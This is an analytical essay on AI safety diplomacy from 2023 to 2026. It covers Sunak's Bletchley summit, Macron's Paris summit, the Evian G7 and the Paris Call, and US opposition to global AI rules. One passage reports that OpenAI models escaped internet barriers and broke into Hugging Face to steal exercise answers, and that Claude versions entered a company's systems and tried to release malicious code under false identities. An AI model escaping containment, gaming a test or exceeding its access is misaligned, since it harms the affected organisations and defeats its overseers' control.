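Any British prime minister in 2023 would have heard the same warnings. DeepMind is based in London, OpenAI and Anthropic were opening offices there, and their chief executives were touring capitals. Britain already had an AI strategy, and after leaving the European Union its governments were looking for areas in which to lead. Most leaders would probably have set up some kind of taskforce and held a conference of ministers and companies.

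Starmer is a more useful comparison with Sunak than Truss, who beat Sunak in the Conservative leadership contest of 2022 but lasted seven weeks in office, too short a time to show what she would have done about AI. The New Statesman reported that Labour, in opposition, wanted companies to report to a regulator before training models above a certain capability, and that Starmer mocked Sunak for "fanboying" over Musk. A Labour prime minister in 2023 might well have put a domestic law first and held a summit later, if at all.

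Hassabis advised both Sunak and Starmer. He briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, and in November 2024 he was the guest at the cabinet meeting where, according to the New Statesman (2026), Starmer's ministers agreed their commitment to AI. Sunak responded with a safety summit, while Starmer's government declined to sign the Paris summit declaration in February 2025. The two responses are hard to compare because by then Donald Trump had won the American election and political interest in safety was fading. Had Starmer been in office in 2023, he might have acted more like Sunak, who might himself have found nobody willing to attend a safety summit in 2025.

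In Kingdon's terms, a policy window opened in the spring of 2023. Sunak did not create it, but he used it quickly and made two decisions that a typical British prime minister would probably not have made. He called a leaders' summit on extreme risks at six months' notice, despite doubts among his officials that are known mainly from his own recollection. He also invited China despite public objections, when leaving it out would have done him no political harm at home. A successor to Truss with less interest in AI would have had little reason to defy those objections. Without Sunak, Britain would probably still have had a body that tests models, but a declaration on catastrophic risk signed by both the United States and China would have been much less likely in 2023.

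## Emmanuel Macron, from the Paris summit to the G7 at Évian

At Bletchley Park, France agreed to host the next summit that leaders would attend in person. President Emmanuel Macron therefore took over a series of meetings whose subject, founding text and guest list Sunak had chosen. France had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, but less than three weeks later Macron's government was trying to keep binding rules for the most capable models out of the European Union's AI Act.

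### National champions and open models

The AI Act was close to completion in November 2023. The European Parliament wanted legal duties for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France had a company to protect in Mistral AI, which had started in Paris that spring and hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former digital minister under Macron, was advising Mistral and owned shares in it.

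The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for the most powerful models and exempted open-source developers from some of the lighter ones. Macron complained within days that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. Pouget (2024), in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, judged that France had almost caused the whole law to fail.

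Macron's aims predated Mistral. Since at least 2018, he had promoted openness in AI, where developers publish their models and software for others to use and change. Openness suits a country that is behind in AI because its companies can build on other people's work instead of paying leading developers for access. Macron also wanted Europe to follow a "third way", independent of the United States and China. Pouget traced this ambition to Charles de Gaulle.

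A commission appointed by the French government set out a rationale for these aims in March 2024. Its report largely dismissed the extreme risks of AI as hype and suggested that talk of them benefited large American companies by helping to justify barriers against newcomers. One of its examples was Biden's executive order, which required American cloud providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as an attempt to slow down and spy on foreign developers, although the order also imposed reporting duties on American AI companies.

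The commission's members included Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Anne Bouverot, who co-chaired the commission, became Macron's envoy for the summit. Industry therefore had a strong voice in preparing the French position. But Macron was arguing for openness five years before Mistral existed, so the company more likely reinforced his views than supplied them.

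### A president without a majority

In June 2024, after his party lost badly in the European elections, Macron dissolved the National Assembly. The new Assembly had three large blocs, none with a majority. In December it voted out Michel Barnier's government, the first to fall that way since 1962. François Bayrou then became the fourth prime minister of the year. Macron could stay until May 2027, but the constitution barred him from running for a third consecutive term.

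Macron's weakness in parliament made it hard to pass a budget or a law, but it hardly affected what he could do at a summit, since French presidents by custom lead on foreign policy. He therefore had good reason to prefer results that came from outside parliament, such as foreign investment or a leading role in world affairs, and the Paris summit offered him both.

It is hard to say whether he also hoped to recover some popularity. AI was not an obvious choice for that purpose, since Pouget noted that French public opinion, like expert opinion, leaned towards caution about it. The policy also came before the crisis. By July 2024, only weeks after the dissolution, France had already played down the dangers of frontier AI in its plans for the summit. Trump had not yet won the American election, so Macron was not adjusting to him.

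### How the host changed the subject

Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and Macron called his the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, interpreted "action" as the adoption of AI. Macron was extending a change that South Korea had begun in May 2024, when it dropped "safety" from the name of its interim summit and added innovation and inclusion to the themes. The new name affects what counts as success, because a host who promises action can point to projects and money rather than having to explain which dangers governments have reduced.

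French officials then divided the preparations into five tracks: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety became one topic within the trust track, where it shared attention with disinformation and other subjects. The wider agenda gave trade unions, artists and development agencies a place they had lacked at Bletchley. It also meant that most of the officials preparing the summit were not working on safety, the subject for which Sunak had started the series.

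The International AI Safety Report, which governments had agreed at Bletchley to support, came out a week before the Paris meeting. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented the findings mostly at side events. About a hundred of these took place over ten days, some on loss of human control, and CSIS described their participants as holding an almost separate summit. Researchers could still discuss extreme risks at these events, but few heads of government attended.

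Macron invited Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, to co-chair the Paris summit. India had signed at Bletchley but had not joined the smaller session on testing. With Modi as co-chair, access to computing power, local languages and the needs of poorer countries became more central to the agenda. A text confined to frontier risks became less likely, because few of the governments that India hoped to speak for had any frontier companies to supervise. Modi was also the natural host for the next summit, so Macron's choice affected the agenda after the Paris summit.

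The guest list was about ten times as long as Sunak's. More than a thousand people, including several dozen heads of state, came to Paris from over a hundred countries. CSIS observed that the larger number made agreement much harder but helped Macron attract investors.

On the eve of the summit, Macron announced that investors would put 109 billion euros into AI in France over the following years. Much of it was to come from abroad, including 30 to 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data-centre campus and 20 billion from the Canadian fund manager Brookfield. Macron compared the total with Stargate, the 500-billion-dollar data-centre plan that Trump had presented in January. Both leaders were announcing what companies intended to spend, and the sums were similar per head, since France has about a fifth as many people as the United States.

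The money gave journalists a large figure to report on the first day and led Macron to make France's nuclear electricity a main subject of his speech at the Grand Palais. He said Americans could "drill, baby, drill", but in France one only had to plug in. He described a European model of AI that protected intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS noted that he had left out fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, on which the European Commission had based its AI policy since 2020. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, also spoke mainly about opportunity and announced a plan for 200 billion euros of European investment.

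Company executives followed their hosts' lead and spoke about innovation and new products. Many had written the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul the year before, but none presented them to the assembled governments.

### The Paris statement beside the Bletchley Declaration

Sixty-one countries and regional bodies, including China and India, signed the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* on 11 February 2025. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The signatories set six priorities, among them wider access to AI, good effects on jobs, less concentrated markets, environmental sustainability and better coordination between governments.

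The practical commitments were modest. Some governments launched an incubator for public-interest AI projects, and others agreed to link observatories that study how AI affects employment. The signatories also promised further talks on energy use but set no targets.

The Paris text deals with safety in one short paragraph near the end. The paragraph commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "notes" the voluntary commitments that companies made there, and promises more work on risks to the integrity of information. In diplomatic drafting, noting something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The text does not use the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", both prominent at Bletchley, and it presents safety mainly as a condition for enjoying the technology's benefits.

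The Paris statement goes further than the Bletchley declaration on other risks, including the power of a few large companies and the electricity that data centres use, which the Bletchley declaration hardly mentioned. The French commission had wanted governments to put these dangers, among others, ahead of extinction.

Macron had weakened the line he inherited and signed the result, which the opening section described as one way of spoiling an agreement. Whether that makes him a spoiler depends on what the other governments would have signed. By February 2025 the Trump administration would probably have rejected a second Bletchley Declaration too. A year earlier, with Biden in office and the British still pressing for one, such a text was achievable, and the French were already beginning to plan a different summit. Macron thus intended to spoil the safety agenda, but by the time he acted,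 it may have had little chance of being agreed anyway.

### A missed opportunity or a correction

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, urged governments not to sign the statement because it was so vague. They argued that models had become much more capable in the fifteen months since Bletchley, which strengthened the case for common tests and limits just as leaders were losing interest in them. Summits are among the few occasions when heads of government give AI their full attention, and they used this one to advertise data centres. Some disappointed European officials told CSIS that they might ask for an end to the series.

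The case for Macron is that Bletchley had been too narrow. Pouget had argued beforehand that many governments worried most about missing the benefits of AI, and that France could represent them better than the United States because it was less tied to the largest technology companies. But he warned that France would have to show that its concerns were genuine and did not merely serve its own would-be national champions. He also thought denying the extreme risks would not be enough, and that Macron needed his own programme for dealing with AI's dangers.

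Later evidence supports the first part of this defence and shows that Macron judged correctly what most governments wanted to talk about. In 2026 the United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before its first global dialogue on AI. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the means to develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

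But a summit can discuss access and jobs without reducing safety to a paragraph, and Macron did not meet Pouget's conditions. The 109 billion euros made France look like a competitor seeking business. The statement offered no new method for handling the risks it named. It brought in dozens of countries that Bletchley had left out, mostly because it required very little of them.

### Company chiefs at the leaders' table

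Sixteen months later, France held the rotating presidency of the G7, and Macron hosted the other leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026. Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026) described how far he went to secure Trump's participation. He moved the date to avoid Trump's birthday celebrations, and invited Kenya after Trump threatened to stay away if South Africa came. He also left off the agenda subjects that Washington would not discuss, including broad rules for digital technology. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had taken a similar approach to the previous year's G7. Since the two hosts are quite different, the reason for their similar approach is more likely to be Trump than either host.

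Macron gave the AI companies unusual prominence by inviting about a dozen of their chiefs to a working lunch with the leaders on the last day. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Amodei and Mensch, and the heads of smaller firms from Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis, and Macron between Amodei and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. Axios' *New global order* (2026) concluded that such companies were now equivalent to nation-states.

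On 12 June, the week before the Évian summit, the Trump administration forbade foreign nationals to use Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply. Amodei therefore came to Évian as the head of a company that could not sell its best products to most of the countries at the summit.

The order changed what Macron needed from the lunch. *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WOKV, reported that he welcomed American officials' new recognition of the dangers of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American companies would lose value if Washington could cut off their customers at will. France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported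 that he was also exploring a scheme to supply the most advanced models through "trusted partners".

### What the leaders adopted and left out

The leaders adopted nine statements, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, but none was specifically about AI. The closest, *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), asks companies to design services to be safe, private and suited to a child's age from the start, and to provide parental controls. Its commitments on AI include chatbots that adapt their language to children and joint measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. All five guest countries, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, supported the text.

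Protecting children had been part of Macron's European model in Paris, so he was promoting something he already believed in. It was also one of the few digital subjects on which Trump and the Europeans could agree. The text was mild as a result, and most of its measures are voluntary, as Chatham House pointed out. In *Test for G7 leaders will be holding tech firms accountable*, the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation welcomed the principle of safe design but detected industry influence in the emphasis on parental controls and digital literacy, which leave much of the work to families.

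On AI more generally, the leaders asked their finance ministers and central bankers to keep discussing its opportunities and risks. They did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own scheme for voluntary reporting by developers on how they manage risks. The omission was odd, because an updated version of the reporting framework had appeared only the month before, alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. Tanner and colleagues note the omission but do not explain it. Macron spoke afterwards of a different initiative, the Global Partnership on AI, which France had founded with Canada.

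### An offer of standards

At the lunch, the company chiefs asked for common rules. Hassabis wanted an American-led standards body that worked closely with other democracies. Amodei also favoured an American-led coalition and urged governments not to "splinter". Altman called for an international forum that would set testing standards, assess capabilities and risks impartially, and give governments a place to cooperate. He argued that companies like his own should not be responsible for these tasks.

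The offer served the companies' interests, since one set of standards costs less to meet than a dozen. It also served governments that feared losing access to frontier models. According to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that agreed standards could help other democracies keep that access. Pouget predicted this bargain in 2024, warning that countries without a better idea would accept security rules in exchange for the technology.

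Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argued in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) that the leaders should accept the offer but change it. He wanted governments and civil society to help write the standards, which should cover fair competition as well as technical matters and be backed by penalties. His model was the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards have force because countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted.

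People at the lunch gave different accounts of what it had settled. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the president described a platform on which democracies would set common standards and share information about cyber threats. He told reporters that this was "exactly what we have agreed upon" and that ministers would meet in September to complete it. Lehane spoke of a forum that the United States would lead. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian company Cohere, recalled several proposals and a consensus that "we need something".

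Trump called the meeting excellent. He told reporters that AI would be "the biggest thing ever" and that "it's both great and could be bad", so everyone had to be careful with it. He added that America was leading China. Axios quoted no promise from him to join a platform or lift the restrictions on Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* found that the lunch produced no binding commitments.

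### From Évian to the Paris Call

At Évian, Macron wanted governments to regulate frontier models better, which he had not asked for in Paris. He said this was because authoritarian regimes or criminals might get hold of the models. A leader can fear such misuse and still regard talk of machines escaping human control as hype. His position in June was therefore compatible with most of what the French commission had written two years before, especially as better security was also his best argument for European access.

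Two accidents that summer made the other danger harder to dismiss. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, described them in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past barriers meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing models, to steal the answers to an exercise they had been set. Later, versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. France held the presidency of the United Nations Security Council in September and called a meeting on AI for the 23rd. Altman attended in person and Amodei by video. Barrot wrote that he himself had decided to summon them, so not all of the French initiative came from the president.

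On 9 November Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security*. He wrote on X that AI posed "real risks to our collective security", in a post quoted in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The full text, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over models as risks. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting a model down, even during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and agree to publish test results that are not sensitive.

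| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that signed | 28 countries and the EU | 61 countries and regional bodies | 9 countries by 10 November |
| United States | yes | no | no |
| China | yes | yes | no |
| Britain | yes | no | yes |
| Companies that signed | none | none | 9 or 10, including OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Risks it stresses | catastrophic harm, misuse, problems of control | unequal access, concentrated markets, energy use, disinformation | misuse for attacks and weapons, loss of control |

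The number of companies is uncertain because the Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese firm named in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the word "verification" in a list of urgent tasks, but the Canadian version does not, so negotiators were apparently still adjusting the text that day. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain joined after the first six governments.

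Macron had gained a stronger text but lost most of his signatories. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, took part but did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the agreement lacked teeth. The agreement sets no common limit on the risk a model may pose. Even on incident reports, the governments promise only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperation would help.

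His position had nevertheless changed. In February 2025 he hosted a statement that reduced safety to a paragraph, and in November 2026 he signed one that was mostly about safety, accepting the fear he had once played down. His economic aims had not changed. The Paris Call warns against stripping the safeguards from open models, but also defends those models as useful for research, and Mistral signed it. Less than a month later, Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026) reported that he was pressing Europe to catch up with the United States and China. He seems to have added safety to his existing programme once accidents and the American export ban had made it a French interest.

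### The last year of a presidency

Macron cannot stand in the election of April 2027, so seeking votes is a poor explanation for what he did in 2026. Concern for his place in history and conviction are both better explanations, though at this stage of his career they lead to much the same actions. France's G7 presidency ends in December 2026, and after that he will have fewer chances to convene anyone. This may help explain why he moved from a lunch in June to a declaration in November and, a day later, to the Élysée's *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter on making AI safer for children.

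Other governments also know when Macron will leave office. A company can keep its promise under the Paris Call whoever governs France, but the common framework for testing will need a government to push it for years. In Euronews' *What AI policy for France's next president?* (2026), the candidates to succeed Macron agreed that France must prepare for upheaval from AI, but disagreed about how to achieve technological independence and what part Europe should play in it. A successor who distrusts European institutions could keep backing the national champions and let the rest of his AI agenda lapse.

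Another French president would probably have changed the Bletchley agenda too, because most French politicians want independence from American technology and Mistral would have lobbied anyone in office. Marine Le Pen, who lost the 2022 presidential run-off to Macron, might have welcomed the same investors, but her party is hostile to international institutions, and it is hard to imagine her co-chairing the summit with India to draft a statement for sixty governments. Macron himself had more to do with the Paris summit's scale and its appeal to poorer countries than with its cooler attitude to safety. It is harder to credit him with the turn back towards safety in 2026, because the accidents and the American ban would have put pressure on any French president, and his foreign minister was at least as active as he was.

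## The Trump administration's opposition to multilateral AI safety language

Under Donald Trump, the United States signed neither of the AI texts that Macron presented in Paris. The statement of February 2025 dealt mainly with access, jobs and energy, while the Paris Call of November 2026 dealt mainly with safety. In the twenty-one months between them, the Trump administration also opposed a scientific panel at the United Nations, sent junior officials to a UN dialogue on AI and set up a forum of its own. Some of the texts it turned down hardly mentioned safety, so dislike of safety rules can explain only part of what it did.

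### Vance in Paris

Trump had been back in office for three weeks when the Paris summit opened, and had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. He sent his vice-president, JD Vance, to the summit on Vance's first foreign trip in the job. Reuters reported beforehand that the delegation would include nobody from the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had announced at Bletchley.

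Vance began by saying he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He set out four aims: American AI should remain the world's standard, regulation should not stifle a young industry, models should be free of ideological bias, and the technology should benefit workers. The future of AI, he said, "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He criticised the European Union's rules on online platforms and data protection for the costs they imposed on American companies. He also warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, plainly meaning China, which was about to sign the summit's statement.

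In a passage of the speech that became more relevant the following year, Vance argued that when a large, established company asks for safety regulation, governments should check whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Macron's own AI commission had made much the same point about American companies in 2024. The French and American governments agreed more on this subject than the refusal to sign suggests.

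The administration did not publish a list of the passages it disliked, so one has to infer its objections from the text and its other policies. The statement's title referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Trump had spent his first weeks in office closing federal diversity programmes and taking the United States out of the Paris climate agreement. The signatories also reaffirmed a commitment to two UN bodies that did not yet exist, a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel. The paragraph on safety is a less likely obstacle because it was short and mild.

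The American refusal to sign had little effect on the sixty-one signatories, because the statement required so little of them, but it meant that the home country of most frontier companies had not endorsed the text. In the same week the European Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Vance's speech can hardly have caused that decision, although some observers connected it with his visit. The Commission announced the decision in its annual work programme, which officials must have drafted before he spoke, and European industry had been lobbying against the law for some time.

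### Britain's refusal

Keir Starmer did not go to Paris and left the summit to his technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement but found that it offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied it was following Washington. Britain did join other initiatives at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

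There were reasons to doubt the denial. Starmer was due to visit Trump at the end of the month and wanted to avoid American tariffs. Britain's AI Safety Institute also depended on American companies for access to their models. Refusing alongside the United States was also easier than refusing alone.

Britain's later conduct supports its stated reasons, however. Within days Starmer's government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. In November 2026 Britain, by then under Andy Burnham, signed the Paris Call, which was the more definite kind of text it had wanted in 2025. Macron could therefore probably have won over Britain in 2025 by adding to the statement, but these additions would not have won over the Americans.

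### Kananaskis

When the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the host, Mark Carney, prepared short statements on separate subjects instead of the usual long communiqué. He had good reason to, because the last time Canada hosted the G7, in 2018, Trump withdrew his support for the communiqué by tweet after leaving the country.

The G7 leaders' statement on AI at Kananaskis, *AI for Prosperity*, was mostly about helping governments and small businesses adopt the technology and meeting the resulting demand for electricity. Less than two years earlier, the G7 had issued a code of conduct on how developers of the most advanced AI systems should manage the risks of those systems. The Kananaskis statement kept a general phrase about secure, responsible and trustworthy AI. Trump accepted the statement, although he left the summit a day early because of the war between Israel and Iran.

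The United States had no need to object at Kananaskis, at least in public, because Canada, the host, had drafted a text that was unlikely to provoke an objection. Trump may not have been the reason for the mild wording. Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said a few days earlier that Canada would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", so the Canadian government might have written much the same statement under a different American president. Trump's influence shows more clearly in the format, since Carney would have had less reason to abandon the communiqué if he had expected every leader to stand by it.

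### A proposal and a rejection at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies that the Paris statement had mentioned: a panel of forty scientists to summarise AI research without recommending policy, and a yearly dialogue among governments. The Assembly acted by consensus, and the United States did not force a vote.

Trump addressed the UN General Assembly on 23 September. UN News' *US President Trump criticizes UN, NATO and climate ‘hoax’* (2025) reports that he asked what the purpose of the UN was and complained that it wrote strongly worded letters and never followed them up. But he also said the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust, and that he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The official record, Office of the Federal Register's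 *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City* (2025), lists AI and biological weapons among the subjects of the speech.

The proposal departed from the policy of the previous Republican president. The convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating a way to verify compliance, until George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in 2001. Trump's offer to work on verification shows that he did not oppose every kind of international cooperation on AI. But the plan would have used AI to enforce a biological weapons treaty and put no limits on the companies that develop AI. He also announced no draft or timetable, so the speech is weak evidence of how far he would have gone.

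Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council the next day that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. He described concern about social equity, climate and existential risk as ideological fixations that hindered progress. In his view, good outcomes depended on national independence and cooperation among statesmen, and he expected little from international bureaucracies.

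Neither of the new UN bodies had any power to control AI, so Kratsios was objecting to what they might become. That is a reasonable concern for a government, but it is hard to test. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. When the dialogue held its first meeting in July, the administration sent low-level officials, which let it follow the discussion without lending it any authority.

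These refusals did not stop either body from working. The General Assembly decides by majority, so it can outvote a single government, but a G7 host needs all seven leaders to agree and will take care not to lose one. American opposition therefore changed more at the G7, where nobody voiced it, than at the General Assembly.

### The speech of 22 September 2026

Trump had left most of the argument against global AI rules to Vance and Kratsios until his next speech to the General Assembly, when he made it himself. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) has the fullest version of the sentence. Kratsios had said something similar a year before, which suggests that the sentence expressed settled policy as well as the president's mood.

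Trump explained his opposition by saying that the United States was far ahead of China and everybody else, that whoever mastered the technology first would win, and that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. He also said that the people now warning that AI would kill everyone were the same people who had made false predictions about global warming. The comparison is poor, since the climate has warmed, but it helps explain how he hears such warnings. He has twice taken the United States out of the Paris climate agreement, and a scientific panel, a yearly conference and a call for binding limits on AI must remind him of climate diplomacy.

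Trump said American law enforcement agencies would rein in the AI industry if necessary, according to the Reuters summary in The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026). He also said "we have to be careful" while explaining that his government would now call the technology "super intelligence" because he thought the word "artificial" made it sound fake. Earlier in the speech, he had boasted of removing "every single unnecessary regulation and obstacle to doing business", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Factbase Transcripts*.

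Before the Assembly opened, the leaders of more than twenty countries, most of them European, had taken the opposite position and called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that neither the United States nor China supported the call. The day after the speech, Altman and Amodei were due to brief the Security Council at the session France had called, along with Yoshua Bengio, by now co-chair of the UN panel, and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face.

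In an essay published on 12 September, Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Altman and Elon Musk backed him, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the fears overblown. Trump replied on his own social network that the threat to human existence was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. In the same post he warned that his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he named Amodei.

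Posts like this one are better evidence of Trump's own views than a speech that several officials may have edited. He had also asked his followers to vote on a new name for AI a few days before the speech, which suggests that the subject interested him. A foreign diplomat could have supposed in 2025 that the hard line came from his advisers, but this was difficult to believe after September 2026.

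### Which word he used in Shenzhen

Trump returned to the theme on 19 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. News organisations reported one word of his main sentence differently. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House press pool notes, quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". ABC News' *Trump teases meeting with Putin and Xi, rejects AI regulation* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* (2026) both had "globalist regulation". The Associated Press's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) also used "globalist", as did the Turkish translation of the whole sentence in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026).

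Trump more likely said "globalist" than "robust". Four organisations reported "globalist", it matches what he had said in New York, and a pool reporter taking notes could easily have misheard it. The difference matters because "globalist regulation" covers only rules made abroad or jointly with other countries, while "robust regulation" would include strict American laws. Trump also opposes new American laws on frontier models, though the Shenzhen remark should not be used as evidence of this. ABC News noted that he has repeatedly insisted existing laws go far enough.

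The rest of his remarks were milder than the sentence that made the headlines. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to manage very carefully. Two months earlier he had called the warnings a hoax. He may have changed his mind a little, or he may worry about ordinary misuse but not about human extinction. Either way, he was willing to acknowledge risks in front of twenty other Pacific economies, but not to manage them jointly.

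IANS noted that Trump named no particular rule he wanted to stop. APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, so it was unlikely to produce binding AI rules anyway. Xi Jinping, the host, urged wider use of AI and freer movement of data in his own speech. Trump therefore did not spoil an agreement in Shenzhen, but he told governments that might have considered one how the United States would respond.

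### Pax Silica

The administration does cooperate with other governments on AI when it chooses the subject and the members. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure the supplies that AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and India joined in February 2026. By June, 34 other nations had joined the United States in a Pax Silica statement.

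Pax Silica fits the opening section's description of a rival forum because it has different members and different aims. China belongs to the UN dialogue and signed the 2025 Paris statement, but Pax Silica exists largely to make its members less dependent on Chinese supplies. Members can hope for a secure place in the American supply chain, which neither Macron nor the UN could offer.

Pax Silica has not replaced the older forums. Britain, Japan and India have all stayed in them, and a government can want both reliable chips and common safety tests. The damage to safety talks is more indirect, because a country that depends on Washington for chips has a reason to avoid annoying it over other issues. The ban on foreign use of Anthropic's newest models came in the same month as the Pax Silica statement and showed partners how much access they could lose.

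Using the opening section's three ways of spoiling an agreement, one can sort the administration's main acts as follows.

| Occasion | On offer | American response | Type of act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, February 2025 | statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | did not sign | refusal | 61 others signed |
| Kananaskis, June 2025 | G7 statement on AI for prosperity | accepted | dilution at most, with the host's consent | all seven leaders agreed |
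| UN General Assembly, February 2026 | members of the scientific panel | voted against | refusal | approved, 117 to 2 |
| UN dialogue, July 2026 | discussion among all governments | sent junior officials | partial refusal | went ahead |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | partnership on supply chains | founded it | rival forum | 34 others in the June 2026 statement |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | commitments on safety and security | did not sign | refusal | 9 governments signed |

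The Trump administration has most often objected to multilateral AI safety language through open refusals, which prevented none of the agreements it opposed. But it did endorse the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit, which was voluntary and contained few commitments.

### The administration's case

The White House explained its reasoning most fully in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. According to the plan, international bodies had too often promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct that did not match American values, and Chinese companies had tried to shape technical standards on facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directed American diplomats to resist both. It still acknowledged some dangers of AI, and asked a federal centre to test frontier models for national security risks.

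The argument from sovereignty has a real basis, because most of the companies that would have to obey a global rule on frontier models are American, while most of the governments voting on it would have no such companies and bear little of the cost. A president of either party would hesitate before letting a UN majority decide what American companies may build. But nobody proposed such an arrangement in Paris or in the vote on the panel. The argument is much stronger against the binding measures that European leaders asked for in September 2026.

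The argument about China is that limits would slow American companies but not their Chinese competitors. If so, the United States should refuse any agreement that China has not joined or that nobody can check, but it could still accept one that binds both countries and allows inspection. Trump has been willing to discuss AI with Xi directly. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the United States is ahead "by a lot", since a country with a long lead risks less by being cautious than one that is barely in front.

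He most often gives growth as his reason. He may be right that bad rules written early would delay useful products by years, but the effect of a given text depends on what is in it. A panel that summarises research would not delay any products.

Trump's record fits a distrust of international bodies better than a general dislike of regulation. His administration has intervened forcefully in the AI industry at home. It restricted who could use Anthropic's models, designated the company a supply-chain risk, and held up the release of Mythos. In his post about Amodei, Trump presented this power over AI companies as the alternative to new safeguards.

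The companies' requests for rules are a harder test of the administration's case. Vance's warning about established companies applies here, because OpenAI and Anthropic might gain if common rules made it more expensive for others to catch up. But Amodei asked for a slower pace and full access for outside evaluators, both of which would burden his own company. Huang also had an interest in opposing rules, since Nvidia sells more chips when development is fast. Industry pressure cannot explain Trump's position in 2026, because the industry was divided, and he sided with Huang against the heads of the two leading AI developers.

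### What Americans would have accepted

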